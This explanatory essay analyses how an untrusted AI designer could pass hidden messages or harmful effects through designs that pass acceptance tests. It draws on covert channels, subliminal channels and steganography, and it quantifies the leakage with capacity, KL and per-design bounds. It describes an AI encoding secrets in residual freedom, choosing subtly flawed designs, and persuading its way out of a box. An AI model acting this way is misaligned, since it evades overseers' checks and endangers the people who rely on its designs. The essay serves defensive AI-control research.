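# Bounding the influence an AI designer can pass through approved designs

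## How an approved design can carry a designer's influence

People can use a design without trusting its designer if they can test it. An AI system might propose a machine part, an electronic circuit, a computer program or a gene sequence, and engineers might check it with simulations, measurements or formal proofs and accept it if it passes. These tests establish whether the design does its job, but they seldom determine every detail of it. An AI system with its own aims could use the remaining details to send a message or to steer what happens once the design is in use. Bounding that influence means working out how much an untrusted system could pass through approved designs, and then reducing that amount. The subject draws on computer security, where researchers have studied such leaks since the early 1970s, and on information theory, which supplies the unit of measurement, the bit.

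Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to design a mounting bracket that holds a pump to a steel frame. The bracket must carry the pump's load without bending, weigh less than a set limit and fit the bolt holes already in the frame. The AI system is the *designer*, these tests are the *acceptance criteria*, and all the brackets that would pass make up the *accepted set*. This set is large. The ribs could sit a millimetre further left, and the holes that save weight could be round or oval. The computer file could even list the bracket's surfaces in a different order, since the order affects none of the tests. *Residual freedom* means the choices that the acceptance criteria leave to the designer.

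Suppose eight radii for the bracket's inside corner would all pass. The designer could pick any of them, and someone who knew what each radius stood for could read one of eight messages off the finished part. The engineer would still correctly judge the bracket to be good.

### Lampson's bill

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described the same difficulty for ordinary software. A customer runs a service, a program that belongs to someone else, and has to give it confidential data. The service may do its job badly, or it may pass her data back to its owner. Lampson pointed out that bad work leaves the customer with wrong answers that can support a complaint, while a leak generally leaves no sign. Likewise, a bracket that bends under load fails a test, but one whose corner radius encodes a message bends no more than its neighbours in the accepted set.

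Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and he listed the leaks he could think of. Some are crude: the service can store the data until the service's owner calls it, or write the data to a file in the owner's directory. Others are much harder to spot. For example, the service can vary how heavily it uses the machine, and a second program running at the same time can detect the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

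Lampson's best-known example is the bill. The service's owner needs a copy to collect payment, so nobody can simply close this path. If any total between $41.00 and $41.99 would look reasonable for the job, the service can use the cents to send the owner a number from 0 to 99 that encodes something about the customer's data. A hundred possibilities carry between six and seven bits. Lampson thought that a suitable restriction on the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more drastic measures.

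Lampson proposed a drastic measure called *masking*, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. Customers would even write their own bills. He noted that purchase orders already work this way, since the vendor publishes a price list, the customer computes the sum, and the vendor can refuse the job. For the leak through machine load, the operating system would have to hold the service to the customer's specification, perhaps by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses, which could be inefficient. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested bounding the channel's capacity instead.

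Masking does not carry over well to the bracket. A customer can compute a bill from a price list, but an engineer who could compute the bracket would not have asked for it. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, describes a customer in the same position over her bill. If a complicated proprietary program produces the bill, and she can check only that the total is roughly plausible, the one guarantee she keeps is a ceiling: the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages. (He goes on to argue that a low ceiling on bits need not be a low ceiling on harm.)

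The meaning of "covert channel" has shifted a little since 1973, when Lampson classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel and used "covert channel" only for paths that nobody meant to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine. A wider definition is more useful for designs. A *covert channel* is any path for information that the system's builders did not intend as one, which includes both the cents on a bill and the corner of a bracket.

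### Simmons's prisoners

In Lampson's example, the customer never reads the bill very closely. In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, asked what happens when somebody reads everything. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters on condition that he can read every one and finds it innocent. He allows this because he hopes to fool one of them with a forged letter. The prisoners therefore need a way to tell real letters from forged ones, and a way to hide the plan in letters that the warden reads and approves. Simmons called the second a *subliminal channel*. The general art of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking object is called *steganography*.

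The story came from arms control, in schemes for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. A host country would carry monitoring messages on condition that it could decrypt each one and confirm that it held the agreed content and nothing else. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed how a sender could cheat anyway. In the simplest version, the sender secretly has two encryption keys, while the host believes there is only one. The two keys turn the same message into different encrypted texts, but the host's key decrypts both to the correct message. The sender uses one key to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The host decrypts the text, finds what it expected and passes it on. The receiver, who knows both encryption keys, encrypts the message with each and recovers the bit by checking which result matches the text that arrived.

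This is a small-scale version of the bracket problem. Inspection can confirm that the object is acceptable, but the hidden information is in the choice among several acceptable objects, so reading the message more closely does not help the host.

Such a channel can be large. Simmons studied digital signatures, which are numbers that a sender attaches to a message to prove who sent it. In a new scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir, a signed message took about three times as many bits as the message alone. One third carried the message and another third authenticated it. The remaining third was unused, because every message had an enormous number of valid signatures and the sender picked one at random. Simmons showed that a sender who had given the receiver a secret number beforehand could instead choose a signature that carried as much hidden text as there was open text, and anybody who checked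 the signature would still find it valid. J. M. Pollard broke the scheme in the week after Simmons presented the paper, but the same method works in another scheme, by El Gamal. The unused third is a clear case of residual freedom, because the verification procedure accepts any valid signature and leaves the choice among them to the sender.

### From oracles to designs

Researchers on AI risk came to this question by studying *oracles*, AI systems that can only answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers restricting an oracle's answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", because an oracle limited to these answers would need much longer to manipulate anybody. The paper also warns that every further question, and every further digit in a probability estimate, gives the oracle more room for a secret message. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017)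 makes the worst-case assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible output would lead to its release. Even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through its answers, and one of the paper's two remedies is a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of permitted answers.

Others have taken related approaches. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) looked for safe ways to access the problem-solving abilities of superintelligent systems, and he has also argued for limiting the channels through which such systems could communicate. David Dalrymple (davidad), who works on AI systems that must supply a proof with each output, has proposed an upper bound on how many different behaviours would satisfy a specification.

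Dalrymple's version is closest to the bracket case. A bracket is an answer to a question, and the accepted set is the list of permitted answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's overseers write out their list and can look at each entry before the oracle runs, but the tests define the list of acceptable brackets only implicitly, and it may be longer than anyone supposes.

### Three routes of influence

An approved bracket could carry a message to a person or to another AI system, or it could have a physical effect that requires no reader. These routes need different defences, so it helps to consider them separately.

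A *receiver* is any person or system that could read a message from the design. A human receiver might be an outsider who knows the code, or the engineer herself, if the message is meant to persuade her of something. There is some evidence that a boxed AI could persuade people. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played one in a series of arguments with volunteers, who stood to earn $10 if they kept him in the box. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, he talked his way out in three of five attempts. But these were informal experiments with a handful of people, and an open-ended argument can carry far more information than a bracket. They therefore provide very little evidence about what anyone could achieve with eight corner radii.

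Another AI system is in some ways a more natural receiver for a design than a person is, because software reads files more precisely. Where an engineer sees a 3 mm corner, a program that plans the machining reads 3.0217 mm, and the designer can set the last digits freely. The receiver might even be the designer itself on a later job. Lampson started from the requirement that a confined program be memoryless, unable to keep information from one call to the next. But if the company archives the bracket design and shows the archive to the same AI system a month later, the system has a memory, even if the software around it is built to prevent one.

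The remaining route is through the built object rather than through people who read the design. Suppose the load test applies a steady force for an hour, and some of the brackets that pass it would crack after two years of vibration from the pump. A designer that picks one of those brackets affects the world without telling anyone anything. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* mentions this kind of influence in the form of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills". The effect could also be mild, and even welcome. If only one make of milling machine can cut the proposed shape, the workshop may buy that machine, and the designer will have influenced the purchase.

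Destroying the file after machining and keeping other AI systems away from the part would prevent many readers from getting a message, but it would not remove the crack. A fatigue test would catch the crack but might do nothing about messages, since brackets that carry them can be structurally sound.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The measures used here come from telecommunications. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon deliberately set aside the meaning of messages. He argued that what matters to a telephone engineer is that the actual message is selected from a set of possible messages. This fits a bracket selected from an accepted set fairly well, but because the measures ignore meaning, they do not distinguish a trivial message from a disastrous one.

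*Entropy* measures how unpredictable an outcome is. If the outcome $x$ has probability $p(x)$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die has about 2.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 6. Loading the die lowers its entropy. *Entropy and Mutual Information* (Learned-Miller, 2013) gives the example of a die that shows 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 5 and 6 an eighth of the time each, and never 3 or 4. Its entropy is 1.75 bits. Likewise, the corner radius has 3 bits of entropy if all eight values are equally likely, and much less if the designer nearly always picks the one that is cheapest to cut.

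High entropy does not show that anyone is sending anything. For that one needs *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals, on average, about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Here $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. If you roll a die and tell a friend only whether the number is even, she goes from six equally likely numbers to three. Her uncertainty falls from 2.58 bits to 1.58, so the mutual information between the roll and what you told her is exactly 1 bit. Independent quantities, such as the rolls of two separate dice, have zero mutual information. If the designer picks the corner radius by a fair random draw, the radius has 3 bits of entropy but no mutual information with anything the designer knows. If it picks the radius according to something it has read in the customer's files, the mutual information between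 the two can be as high as 3 bits, even though the bracket may be identical to one with a randomly chosen radius.

Reading errors reduce the information that gets through by more than one might guess. In an example from the course site Complexity Explorer, Alice tosses a fair coin and reports the result to Bob over a line that garbles one report in eight. Bob is right seven times out of eight, but each report gives him only 0.46 bits of information because he still has 0.54 bits of uncertainty about the toss.

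*Capacity* is the largest mutual information that any way of using the channel could achieve, and so the most information that the channel can reliably carry per use:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Someone who may leave a die on a table with any face up has a channel with a capacity of 2.58 bits. If she always leaves it showing a 2, she sends no information, but the capacity is still 2.58 bits. Capacity depends on what the designer could choose and how well a receiver could read the choice. It therefore suits an overseer who does not trust the designer, because the overseer does not have to guess the designer's intentions.

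Shannon gave the example of a noisy line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with zeros and ones equally likely, and gets one in a hundred wrong. Although about 990 digits a second arrive correctly, the line transmits only 919 bits of information a second, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If the noise made half the digits wrong, the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. Any less noise than that reduces the channel's capacity but leaves it above zero. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, a suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes. Lampson applied this to confinement, concluding that a service can leak its data through its effect on the machine's load, however small that effect is, as long as it is not zero.

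The guarantee applies to long messages, which let a code spread each piece of information over many symbols. A designer that can adjust only one corner can't do this, and a worn cutting tool might spoil its only signal. But a bracket can have dozens of adjustable features, and a workshop may order a new bracket every week, so a designer could spread a message over many features and orders.

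## What a bit of influence measures

People measure several quantities besides capacity in bits, and these can differ enormously for the same bracket. Suppose the design file takes up two megabytes, or 16 million bits, and about a trillion files would pass the tests. The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40, so 40 bits are enough to identify which accepted file the designer submitted. The overseers can't learn anything about how the designer chose from either the file size or the logarithm of the number of accepted designs.

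Two further quantities depend on the designer's choice. *Message bits* measure how much a receiver can learn from the design about the designer's hidden state. The hidden state is anything the designer knows or wants that the overseers cannot see, such as the contents of a customer's files. *Selection bits* measure how far the designer's choice departs from a *reference distribution*, which gives the probability of each accepted design if the designer aimed only to pass the tests.

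### One bracket, four numbers

A file can be large without carrying any message. If the designer would submit the same two-megabyte design whatever it had read in the customer's files, nobody can learn anything about those files from the bracket, and the message bits are zero. A random surface texture could add millions of bits to the file, but like a randomly drawn corner radius, it would carry no message.

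The number of accepted designs limits how much information the message can carry. A designer choosing one of a trillion accepted files can send at most 40 message bits, however large the file is.

A designer with two accepted files to choose from has one bit of choice, even if the files differ in thousands of places. This is different from controlling one bit in a file, because the designer can pick either file but cannot change just one place in it. Commenters on *How to safely use an optimizer*, a proposal for getting useful designs out of an untrusted system, made this distinction when somebody suggested that a single bit could decide which database a plan uses. If the overseers select the two files at random, they probably won't give the designer the choice it most wants.

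In the alloy example, four alloys would pass, the reference distribution gives each a probability of one quarter, and the designer always specifies the same one. This choice carries no message bits, because it never varies with anything the designer knows. But it carries two selection bits, because the designer has made certain something that would otherwise have happened one time in four. If that alloy corrodes in salt air and the pump is on a ship, the choice matters a good deal even though it conveys no message.

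### Optimization power

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on this kind of steering, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a measure over the outcomes, which for a finite set can be a simple count. One takes the outcome that actually happened, finds the share of all outcomes that are at least as good, and takes the base-2 logarithm of one over that share:

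$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{Q(\text{outcomes at least as good as } x)}.$$

Reaching the second-best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

Yudkowsky described the measure $Q$ as the probabilities expected without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this explicit by replacing the count with a default distribution, which gives the probabilities expected if nobody acts or if somebody takes a default action. Two bits then mean that the default had a one-in-four chance of doing at least as well.

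The ranking causes trouble when the designer is untrusted. Yudkowsky himself asked how anyone would know that no mind had wanted the exact random-looking string that 30 coin flips produced. The bracket's overseers know how the engineers rank designs, but not how the designer does. Suppose the engineers rank the eight corner radii by cost, and the designer always picks the most expensive. Its optimization power is zero by the engineers' ranking, because all eight radii are at least as good as the one it picked, but 3 bits by a ranking that puts this radius first.

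A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that the measure ignores effort. If one button brings about the best possible world and another dispenses a taco, pressing the first scores far higher, although both are equally easy to press. This seems a fair objection to a measure of ability, but it matters less for approved designs, because a bracket that cracks does the same damage whether or not the designer found it hard to devise.

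### Divergence from a reference distribution

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, needs no ranking. It compares the designer's distribution over designs, $P$, with the reference distribution, $Q$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the standard definition, which with base-2 logarithms is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

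Each design has a ratio of its probability under the designer to its probability under the reference. The divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, weighted by how often the designer produces each design. A designer that always picks the expensive radius has a divergence of 3 bits, and one that always picks the same alloy has a divergence of 2 bits, regardless of anyone's preferences. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if the designer ever submits a design that has zero probability under the reference.

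This makes KL divergence a natural measure of selection bits, and it also connects them to message bits. Write $P_s$ for the designer's distribution when its hidden state is $s$, and $\bar P$ for the average of these distributions over all hidden states. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(P_s \,\|\, Q)\big] = I(S;X) + D(\bar P \,\|\, Q).$$

The left side is the average number of selection bits. The right side is the number of message bits available to a receiver who sees the whole design, plus a steady lean away from the reference. This lean reveals nothing about the hidden state. It cannot be negative, so a limit on average selection bits also limits message bits, whichever reference the overseers choose.

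For example, a designer might learn a yes-or-no secret, with both answers equally likely, and specify alloy A for yes and alloy B for no. Each bracket then involves two selection bits. One is the message, and the other is the lean toward A and B, since alloys C and D never appear.

This limit works only if the overseers apply it to the distribution for each hidden state. Someone who collected the designer's brackets for years would see only the average, $\bar P$. A designer could encrypt the customer's secrets and use the result to pick alloys, so that all four turned up equally often, as under the reference. The divergence of the average would be zero, but a receiver with the key could still recover two bits from every bracket. Simmons's sender did much the same with digital signatures, by putting a message in place of the scheme's random number.

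### A rare bad design under two kinds of limit

Some accepted brackets may be dangerous in ways the tests miss, such as cracking after two years of vibration. Let $p$ be the probability that a draw from the reference distribution is one of these. The overseers need to know how likely a dangerous bracket becomes when an untrusted designer chooses the design, which depends heavily on the kind of limit they place on the designer.

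A *per-design limit* applies to each design separately: the designer can make no design more than $2^k$ times likelier than it is under the reference. Adding up over the set $B$ of bad designs gives

$$P(B) = \sum_{x\in B} P(x) \le 2^k \sum_{x\in B} Q(x) = 2^k p.$$

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves a limit of this kind for quantilizers, systems that choose at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of a reference distribution. A quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, so choosing from the top 1/1,024 corresponds to $k = 10$. The same reasoning limits expected harm. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports Jessica Taylor's result that choosing from the top tenth does, on average, at most ten times as much harm as choosing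 from the whole reference distribution.

A *KL limit* is looser, and requires only that $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ be at most $k$ bits. To see what it allows, sort all the designs into two bins, bad and not bad, and write $a$ for $P(B)$. Merging designs into bins can never increase the divergence, so

$$a\log_2\frac{a}{p} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-p} \le k.$$

The left side can be rearranged as

$$a\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p} - h(a),$$

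where $h(a)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $a$. The middle term is never negative, and $h(a)$ is never more than 1 bit. Dropping the middle term and replacing $h(a)$ with 1 leaves $a\log_2(1/p) \le k+1$, or

$$P(B) \le \frac{k+1}{\log_2(1/p)}.$$

If $p = 2^{-30}$, a little under one in a billion, and $k = 10$, the probability of a bad bracket is at most $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, under the per-design limit. Under the KL limit, the bound is 11/30, about 0.37.

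The derivation doesn't loosen the bound too much, at least for these numbers. Solving the two-bin inequality exactly gives 0.365, so a designer could stay within 10 bits of KL divergence and submit a bad bracket more than a third of the time. The formula is much looser for small budgets. With $k = 0$ it gives 1/30, although a designer with no divergence must match the reference and so submits a bad bracket with probability exactly $p$.

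### Why a limit on the average is so much weaker

KL divergence is an average, so a designer can use nearly all of its budget on one rare event. In the worked example, the probability of the bad brackets rises from $2^{-30}$ to 0.365, a ratio of about 390 million, whose logarithm is roughly 28.5. The bad brackets then occur 36.5% of the time, so they contribute about 10.4 bits to the average. The other brackets become less likely, which subtracts about 0.4 bits and leaves a total of about 10. The per-design limit rules this out because it caps every ratio at 1,024.

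The KL limit does not set the same cap on the ratio for every outcome. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026), a paper on training systems to cope with errors in their model of the world, derives a bound on how much more likely any one outcome can become under such a limit. The bound has the outcome's reference probability in the denominator, so it is larger for rarer outcomes.

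Even a small KL limit allows a rare design to become much more likely. Kwa and colleagues approximate the KL divergence needed to raise a rare outcome's probability from $q$ to a small probability $\alpha$ as $\alpha\log_2(\alpha/q)$ bits. By that formula, raising a bracket's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred takes less than a quarter of a bit. A per-design limit of a quarter of a bit would let that probability rise by only 19%, which leaves it at roughly one in a billion.

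*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) compares the KL limit with an intermediate one based on *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average ratio minus one, again averaged over the designs the designer produces. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so very large ratios add much less to it than to chi-squared divergence. Russo proves that under a fixed chi-squared limit, the largest possible probability of a rare action shrinks like $\sqrt{p}$. Under a fixed KL limit, it shrinks only like $1/\log(1/p)$.

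A designer that makes no design more than 1,024 times likelier has a chi-squared divergence of at most 1,023, and any designer with a chi-squared divergence that low has a KL divergence of at most 10 bits. With $p = 2^{-30}$, the per-design limit allows a bad bracket about one time in a million, the chi-squared limit about one time in a thousand, and the KL limit more than one time in three.

Because of the logarithm, better tests also help much less under a KL limit. If the engineers made bad brackets a million times rarer under the reference, so that $p$ fell to about $2^{-50}$, the per-design bound would also fall a millionfold, but the KL bound would fall only from 0.37 to 0.22.

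People who train AI systems often rely on KL limits. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that penalising KL divergence keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference. I think the worked numbers qualify that claim. With a 10-bit budget, a probability $p$ of one in a billion under the reference is not nearly low enough. To guarantee a risk of at most one in a million, $\log_2(1/p)$ would have to be about 10 million.

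In some cases the reference probability really is tiny. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that would get a high score from a reward model, a program that grades a language model's answers. The highest-scoring text they found had a probability of around $2^{-1933}$ under the original language model. Producing it one time in a hundred would take about 19 bits of KL divergence, so a 10-bit limit would hold its probability to about half a per cent. A long text can be that improbable because it consists of many separate choices, whereas a bad bracket might need only one unlucky choice of alloy.

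Overseers may care more about expected damage than about the probability of a bad design. The per-design limit keeps expected damage within $2^k$ times what it would be under the reference. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit gives no such guarantee when the reference distribution has a heavy tail, meaning roughly that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Their construction assigns a total probability of $c/t$ to all outcomes larger than a huge size $t$. These outcomes add about $c$ to the average, however large $c$ is, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. If the tail is light, a KL limit does bound the average. The rewards they measured looked mostly light-tailed, but those rewards are a poor guide to the damage done by failed machinery.

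### Choosing the reference

All of these figures depend on the reference distribution, which the overseers have to obtain somehow. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and anyone who can write down a default distribution that reflects this has already mostly worked out which tasks are hard. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a similar question about quantilizers. Picking at random from a large heap of apples is very likely safe if only one is rotten, but somebody has to supply a trustworthy heap.

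For the bracket, even "choose uniformly at random" is ambiguous. A file can list a bracket's surfaces in any order, so a bracket with 10 surfaces can be saved as about 3.6 million different files, and one with 12 surfaces as about 479 million. The 12-surface bracket is therefore 132 times likelier than the 10-surface one if we choose uniformly among files, but equally likely if we choose uniformly among shapes. A designer that always submitted 12-surface brackets would score differently under the two references.

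One could instead base the reference on what trusted people do. MIRI's announcement suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, but warns that the results depend strongly on how one specifies this distribution. In practice the overseers would probably have to train a model on human designs, and Cohen and colleagues show how that can go wrong. Suppose trusted engineers never specify a certain brittle alloy. A model trained on a limited number of their designs can't rule the alloy out, so it gives it one chance in a thousand. The engineers' distribution diverges from the model's by only about 0.0014 bits. A designer that copies the model exactly has no selection bits relative to the model, but its divergence from the engineers is infinite because it sometimes specifies the alloy.

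Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse in unfamiliar situations, where a careful model has to leave some probability for simple behaviour that it has never seen. A system pursuing its own goal can then amplify that probability while increasing the KL divergence only slightly. They tested part of this argument by training a language model, and found that it exploited the fact that its reference model did not rule out simple behaviour. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

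I think the best reply to the objection is that the overseers can define the reference by a fixed public sampling procedure, so they don't need the one true default. Before the designer sees the job, the overseers publish a program that uses public random numbers to draw each dimension and the alloy from stated ranges. The program writes the surfaces in a fixed order, runs the tests, and starts again if the bracket fails. The first bracket to pass is a draw from the reference distribution. Somebody still chose the ranges, but they did so publicly and without the designer's input. Selection bits then have a definite meaning, as heights do once surveyors agree on a sea level.

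If only one random candidate in a trillion trillion passes, the program might be far too slow to run, but it would still define the reference. *How to safely use an optimizer* takes a uniform draw from the acceptable outputs as its ideal. It proposes adding random constraints to approximate such a draw while the untrusted system does the searching.

A public procedure sets the baseline for the selection bits, but it does not make $p$ small. If the overseers could run the program and check its brackets thoroughly, $N$ draws without a bad one would let them say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/N$. Showing that $p$ is below $2^{-30}$ would take more than three billion brackets, each shaken for the equivalent of two years. The overseers would probably have to argue for a figure using what they know about metal fatigue.

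For some kinds of design, $p$ may not be small. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* argued that there are vastly more ways for a computer system to be insecure than secure, so insecurity is the default. If half of the accepted programs under the reference had a serious flaw, a designer that could at most double each program's probability could submit a flawed one every time.

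## Counting the choices an acceptance test leaves open

Selection bits depend on a reference distribution, which overseers may struggle to agree on. The maximum number of message bits depends only on how many designs the test accepts. If it accepts $M$ designs, the designer can send at most $\log_2 M$ message bits, however cleverly it chooses among them. A trillion accepted files, for example, allow at most 40.

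### The upper limit

Write $S$ for the designer's hidden state and $X$ for the design it submits. Then

$$I(S;X) = H(X) - H(X\mid S) \le H(X) \le \log_2 M.$$

$H(X\mid S)$ is never negative, so dropping it cannot lower the total. The last step holds because the entropy of $M$ possibilities is highest when all are equally likely, and it then equals $\log_2 M$. A designer reaches the limit if its hidden state fully determines the design and it uses all $M$ designs equally often.

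Security researchers use the same result to measure how much a program leaks about its secret inputs. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that a program's capacity is the logarithm of the number of outputs it can produce. In an example from *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010), a program divides a secret number by four and reports the remainder plus one. It has four possible outputs, so it leaks at most two bits, however large the secret is. The same paper expresses a limit on leakage as a count, so that a program breaks the policy if its outputs sort the secrets into more than $N$ classes. Overseers could similarly set a *bit budget*, the number of bits they are willing to let through in a given period, by capping the size of the accepted set.

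An analyst who has a program's code can work out which outputs it will produce. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) describes a procedure in which one tool explores the program's possible executions, another counts the distinct outputs, and the base-2 logarithm of the count gives the capacity. Researchers have applied this to tens of thousands of lines of C code. But overseers who cannot predict what an untrusted designer will submit have to count every design that would pass the tests, including many that the designer would never choose.

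The limit also covers a receiver who gets only one guess. Suppose the secret is a four-digit PIN, which the receiver would guess one time in 10,000 without help. If the designer encodes something about the PIN in a choice among eight corner radii, the receiver's chance rises to at most 8 in 10,000. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) reports that a one-guess measure of leakage has the same maximum as Shannon's measure. The 8 in 10,000 is an average over all PINs. If the designer reserved one radius for the PIN 1234, a receiver who saw that radius would be certain of the PIN, but this would happen only once in 10,000 times.

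An acceptance test removes one bit for each halving of the set of accepted candidates, so even a test that passes only one candidate in a million removes only about 20 bits. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) studies hidden messages that must get past a detector. Without noise, the capacity per symbol is the limit, as objects get longer, of the logarithm of the number of objects that pass divided by their length. One of the paper's detectors rejects any binary string with more ones than zeros. Among strings of 101 digits it rejects exactly half, and the $2^{100}$ strings that pass can still carry 100 bits.

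A noisy reading of the design lowers the limit. If the receiver gets an imperfect reading $Y$ of the design $X$, then $I(S;Y) \le I(S;X)$, because reading errors cannot add information about the hidden state $S$. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (Hélouët and Roumy, 2011) gives an example in which a sender chooses among three actions and a receiver sees one of three results. Each action leads to two of the results with equal probability, so each result rules out only one action. Without noise, the channel would carry 1.585 bits per use, but the noise removes one bit and leaves 0.585.

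A real channel can carry much less information than the count of choices allows. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) describes a program that signalled through processor hardware using 257 symbols. That count allows about 8 bits per symbol, but the measured capacity was 4.0 bits.

Noise also makes it easy to undercount. In Hélouët and Roumy's example, any two actions can lead to the same result. Someone who counted only the signals a receiver could tell apart without error would find no usable pair and conclude that nothing gets through. A safe upper limit has to count either all the accepted designs or all the readings the receiver might get.

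### Different files and different objects

Two accepted files can describe the same bracket but differ in, for example, the order in which they list its surfaces. The designer's choice between such files is *freedom of representation*. Accepted files can also describe brackets that behave differently, such as one that cracks after two years and one that does not. The choice between these is *freedom of behaviour*.

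The receiver determines which of these matters. A program that reads the design file can use both. Somebody who handles only the finished part cannot see the order of the surfaces in the file, and neither can the pump, so a physical effect depends on behaviour alone. If there are $B$ possible behaviours and each has $R$ representations, the accepted set contains $BR$ files and the limits add up:

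$$\log_2(BR) = \log_2 B + \log_2 R.$$

The distinction matters because overseers can restrict the representation without making the bracket worse, for instance by sorting the surfaces. But restricting behaviour might rule out the best bracket.

The boundary between differences in the object and differences only in its representation depends on how precisely people make and measure the object. Files that specify radii of 3.0217 mm and 3.0218 mm describe different shapes, but a milling machine accurate to 0.01 mm cannot reliably reproduce the difference. The last two digits therefore make almost no difference to anyone who receives only the part.

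### Four worked counts

Suppose a bracket has fifty dimensions, and each can vary over a range of 0.2 mm without affecting any test. A receiver with a gauge that reads to 0.01 mm can distinguish 20 values of each dimension. Each dimension then carries up to $\log_2 20$, or about 4.32 bits, and all fifty carry

$$50\log_2 20 \approx 216 \text{ bits}.$$

This is enough for a short sentence of about 27 characters at 8 bits each. (Counting both ends of the range would give 21 values per dimension and about 220 bits.)

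The total depends on how precisely the receiver can read each dimension. A gauge that reads only to 0.05 mm can distinguish four values per dimension, which gives 100 bits. A program that reads the file, where each dimension has four decimal places, can distinguish 2,000 values per dimension, which gives about 548 bits.

Suppose the receiver has the finer gauge, but each reading is equally likely to be correct, one step too high or one step too low. The designer could use only every third value, so that no two of the values it uses can give the same reading. That leaves seven values per dimension, or about 140 bits in total. More elaborate codes could not do much better. Each dimension has 22 possible readings, and the error adds $\log_2 3$ bits of uncertainty to each reading, so the fifty dimensions can carry at most about 144 bits.

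These calculations also assume that the tests treat each dimension separately. If a rib must be no thicker than the plate that supports it, and each thickness has the same 20 possible values, only 210 of the 400 pairs pass. The pair then carries 7.7 bits instead of 8.6. A limit on total weight would similarly link all fifty dimensions. Adding up the separate limits still gives a valid upper limit, but it may be higher than necessary.

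The order of 20 interchangeable items is a case of pure representation. If a file may list a bracket's 20 different surfaces in any order, there are $20!$ possible orders, about 2.4 billion billion, and

$$\log_2 20! \approx 61 \text{ bits}.$$

Order can carry information only if the items are distinguishable. Twenty identical lines in a parts list look the same in any order. A bracket with 20 surfaces and the fifty free dimensions above could carry about 277 bits to a program that reads the dimensions to the gauge's precision and also the order in which the surfaces are listed. It could carry only 216 bits to someone who measures the part, because the part doesn't show that order.

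Gene sequences allow a similar choice. Cells build proteins from twenty kinds of amino acid, and DNA specifies each amino acid with a group of three letters called a codon. There are 61 codons for the twenty amino acids, so most amino acids have several *synonymous codons*. Methionine and tryptophan have only one codon each. Nine amino acids have two, isoleucine has three, five have four, and three have six. If all twenty amino acids are equally common, the average choice is

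$$\frac{9\log_2 2 + \log_2 3 + 5\log_2 4 + 3\log_2 6}{20} \approx 1.42 \text{ bits}$$

per amino acid. A protein of 300 amino acids then leaves about 425 bits open, even if the tests fix its amino acid sequence completely. The exact figure depends on the protein, since a stretch of methionine leaves no choice and a stretch of leucine leaves 2.58 bits per amino acid.

Some of the 425 bits can affect behaviour as well as representation. Synonymous codons specify the same amino acids, but they can change how quickly a cell makes the protein and how much of it the cell produces. A test that compares only amino acid sequences would miss these differences.

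The last example is a logic block with ten input wires and one output wire, which has 1,024 possible input combinations. If engineers test 1,000 of them and the block gives the right output every time, the designer can still set the output for each of the 24 untested combinations to either 0 or 1. That allows $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, possible behaviours, so tests that cover nearly 98% of the combinations leave 24 bits of behaviour open. Testing the same share of combinations for a block with 20 inputs would leave 24,576 bits open.

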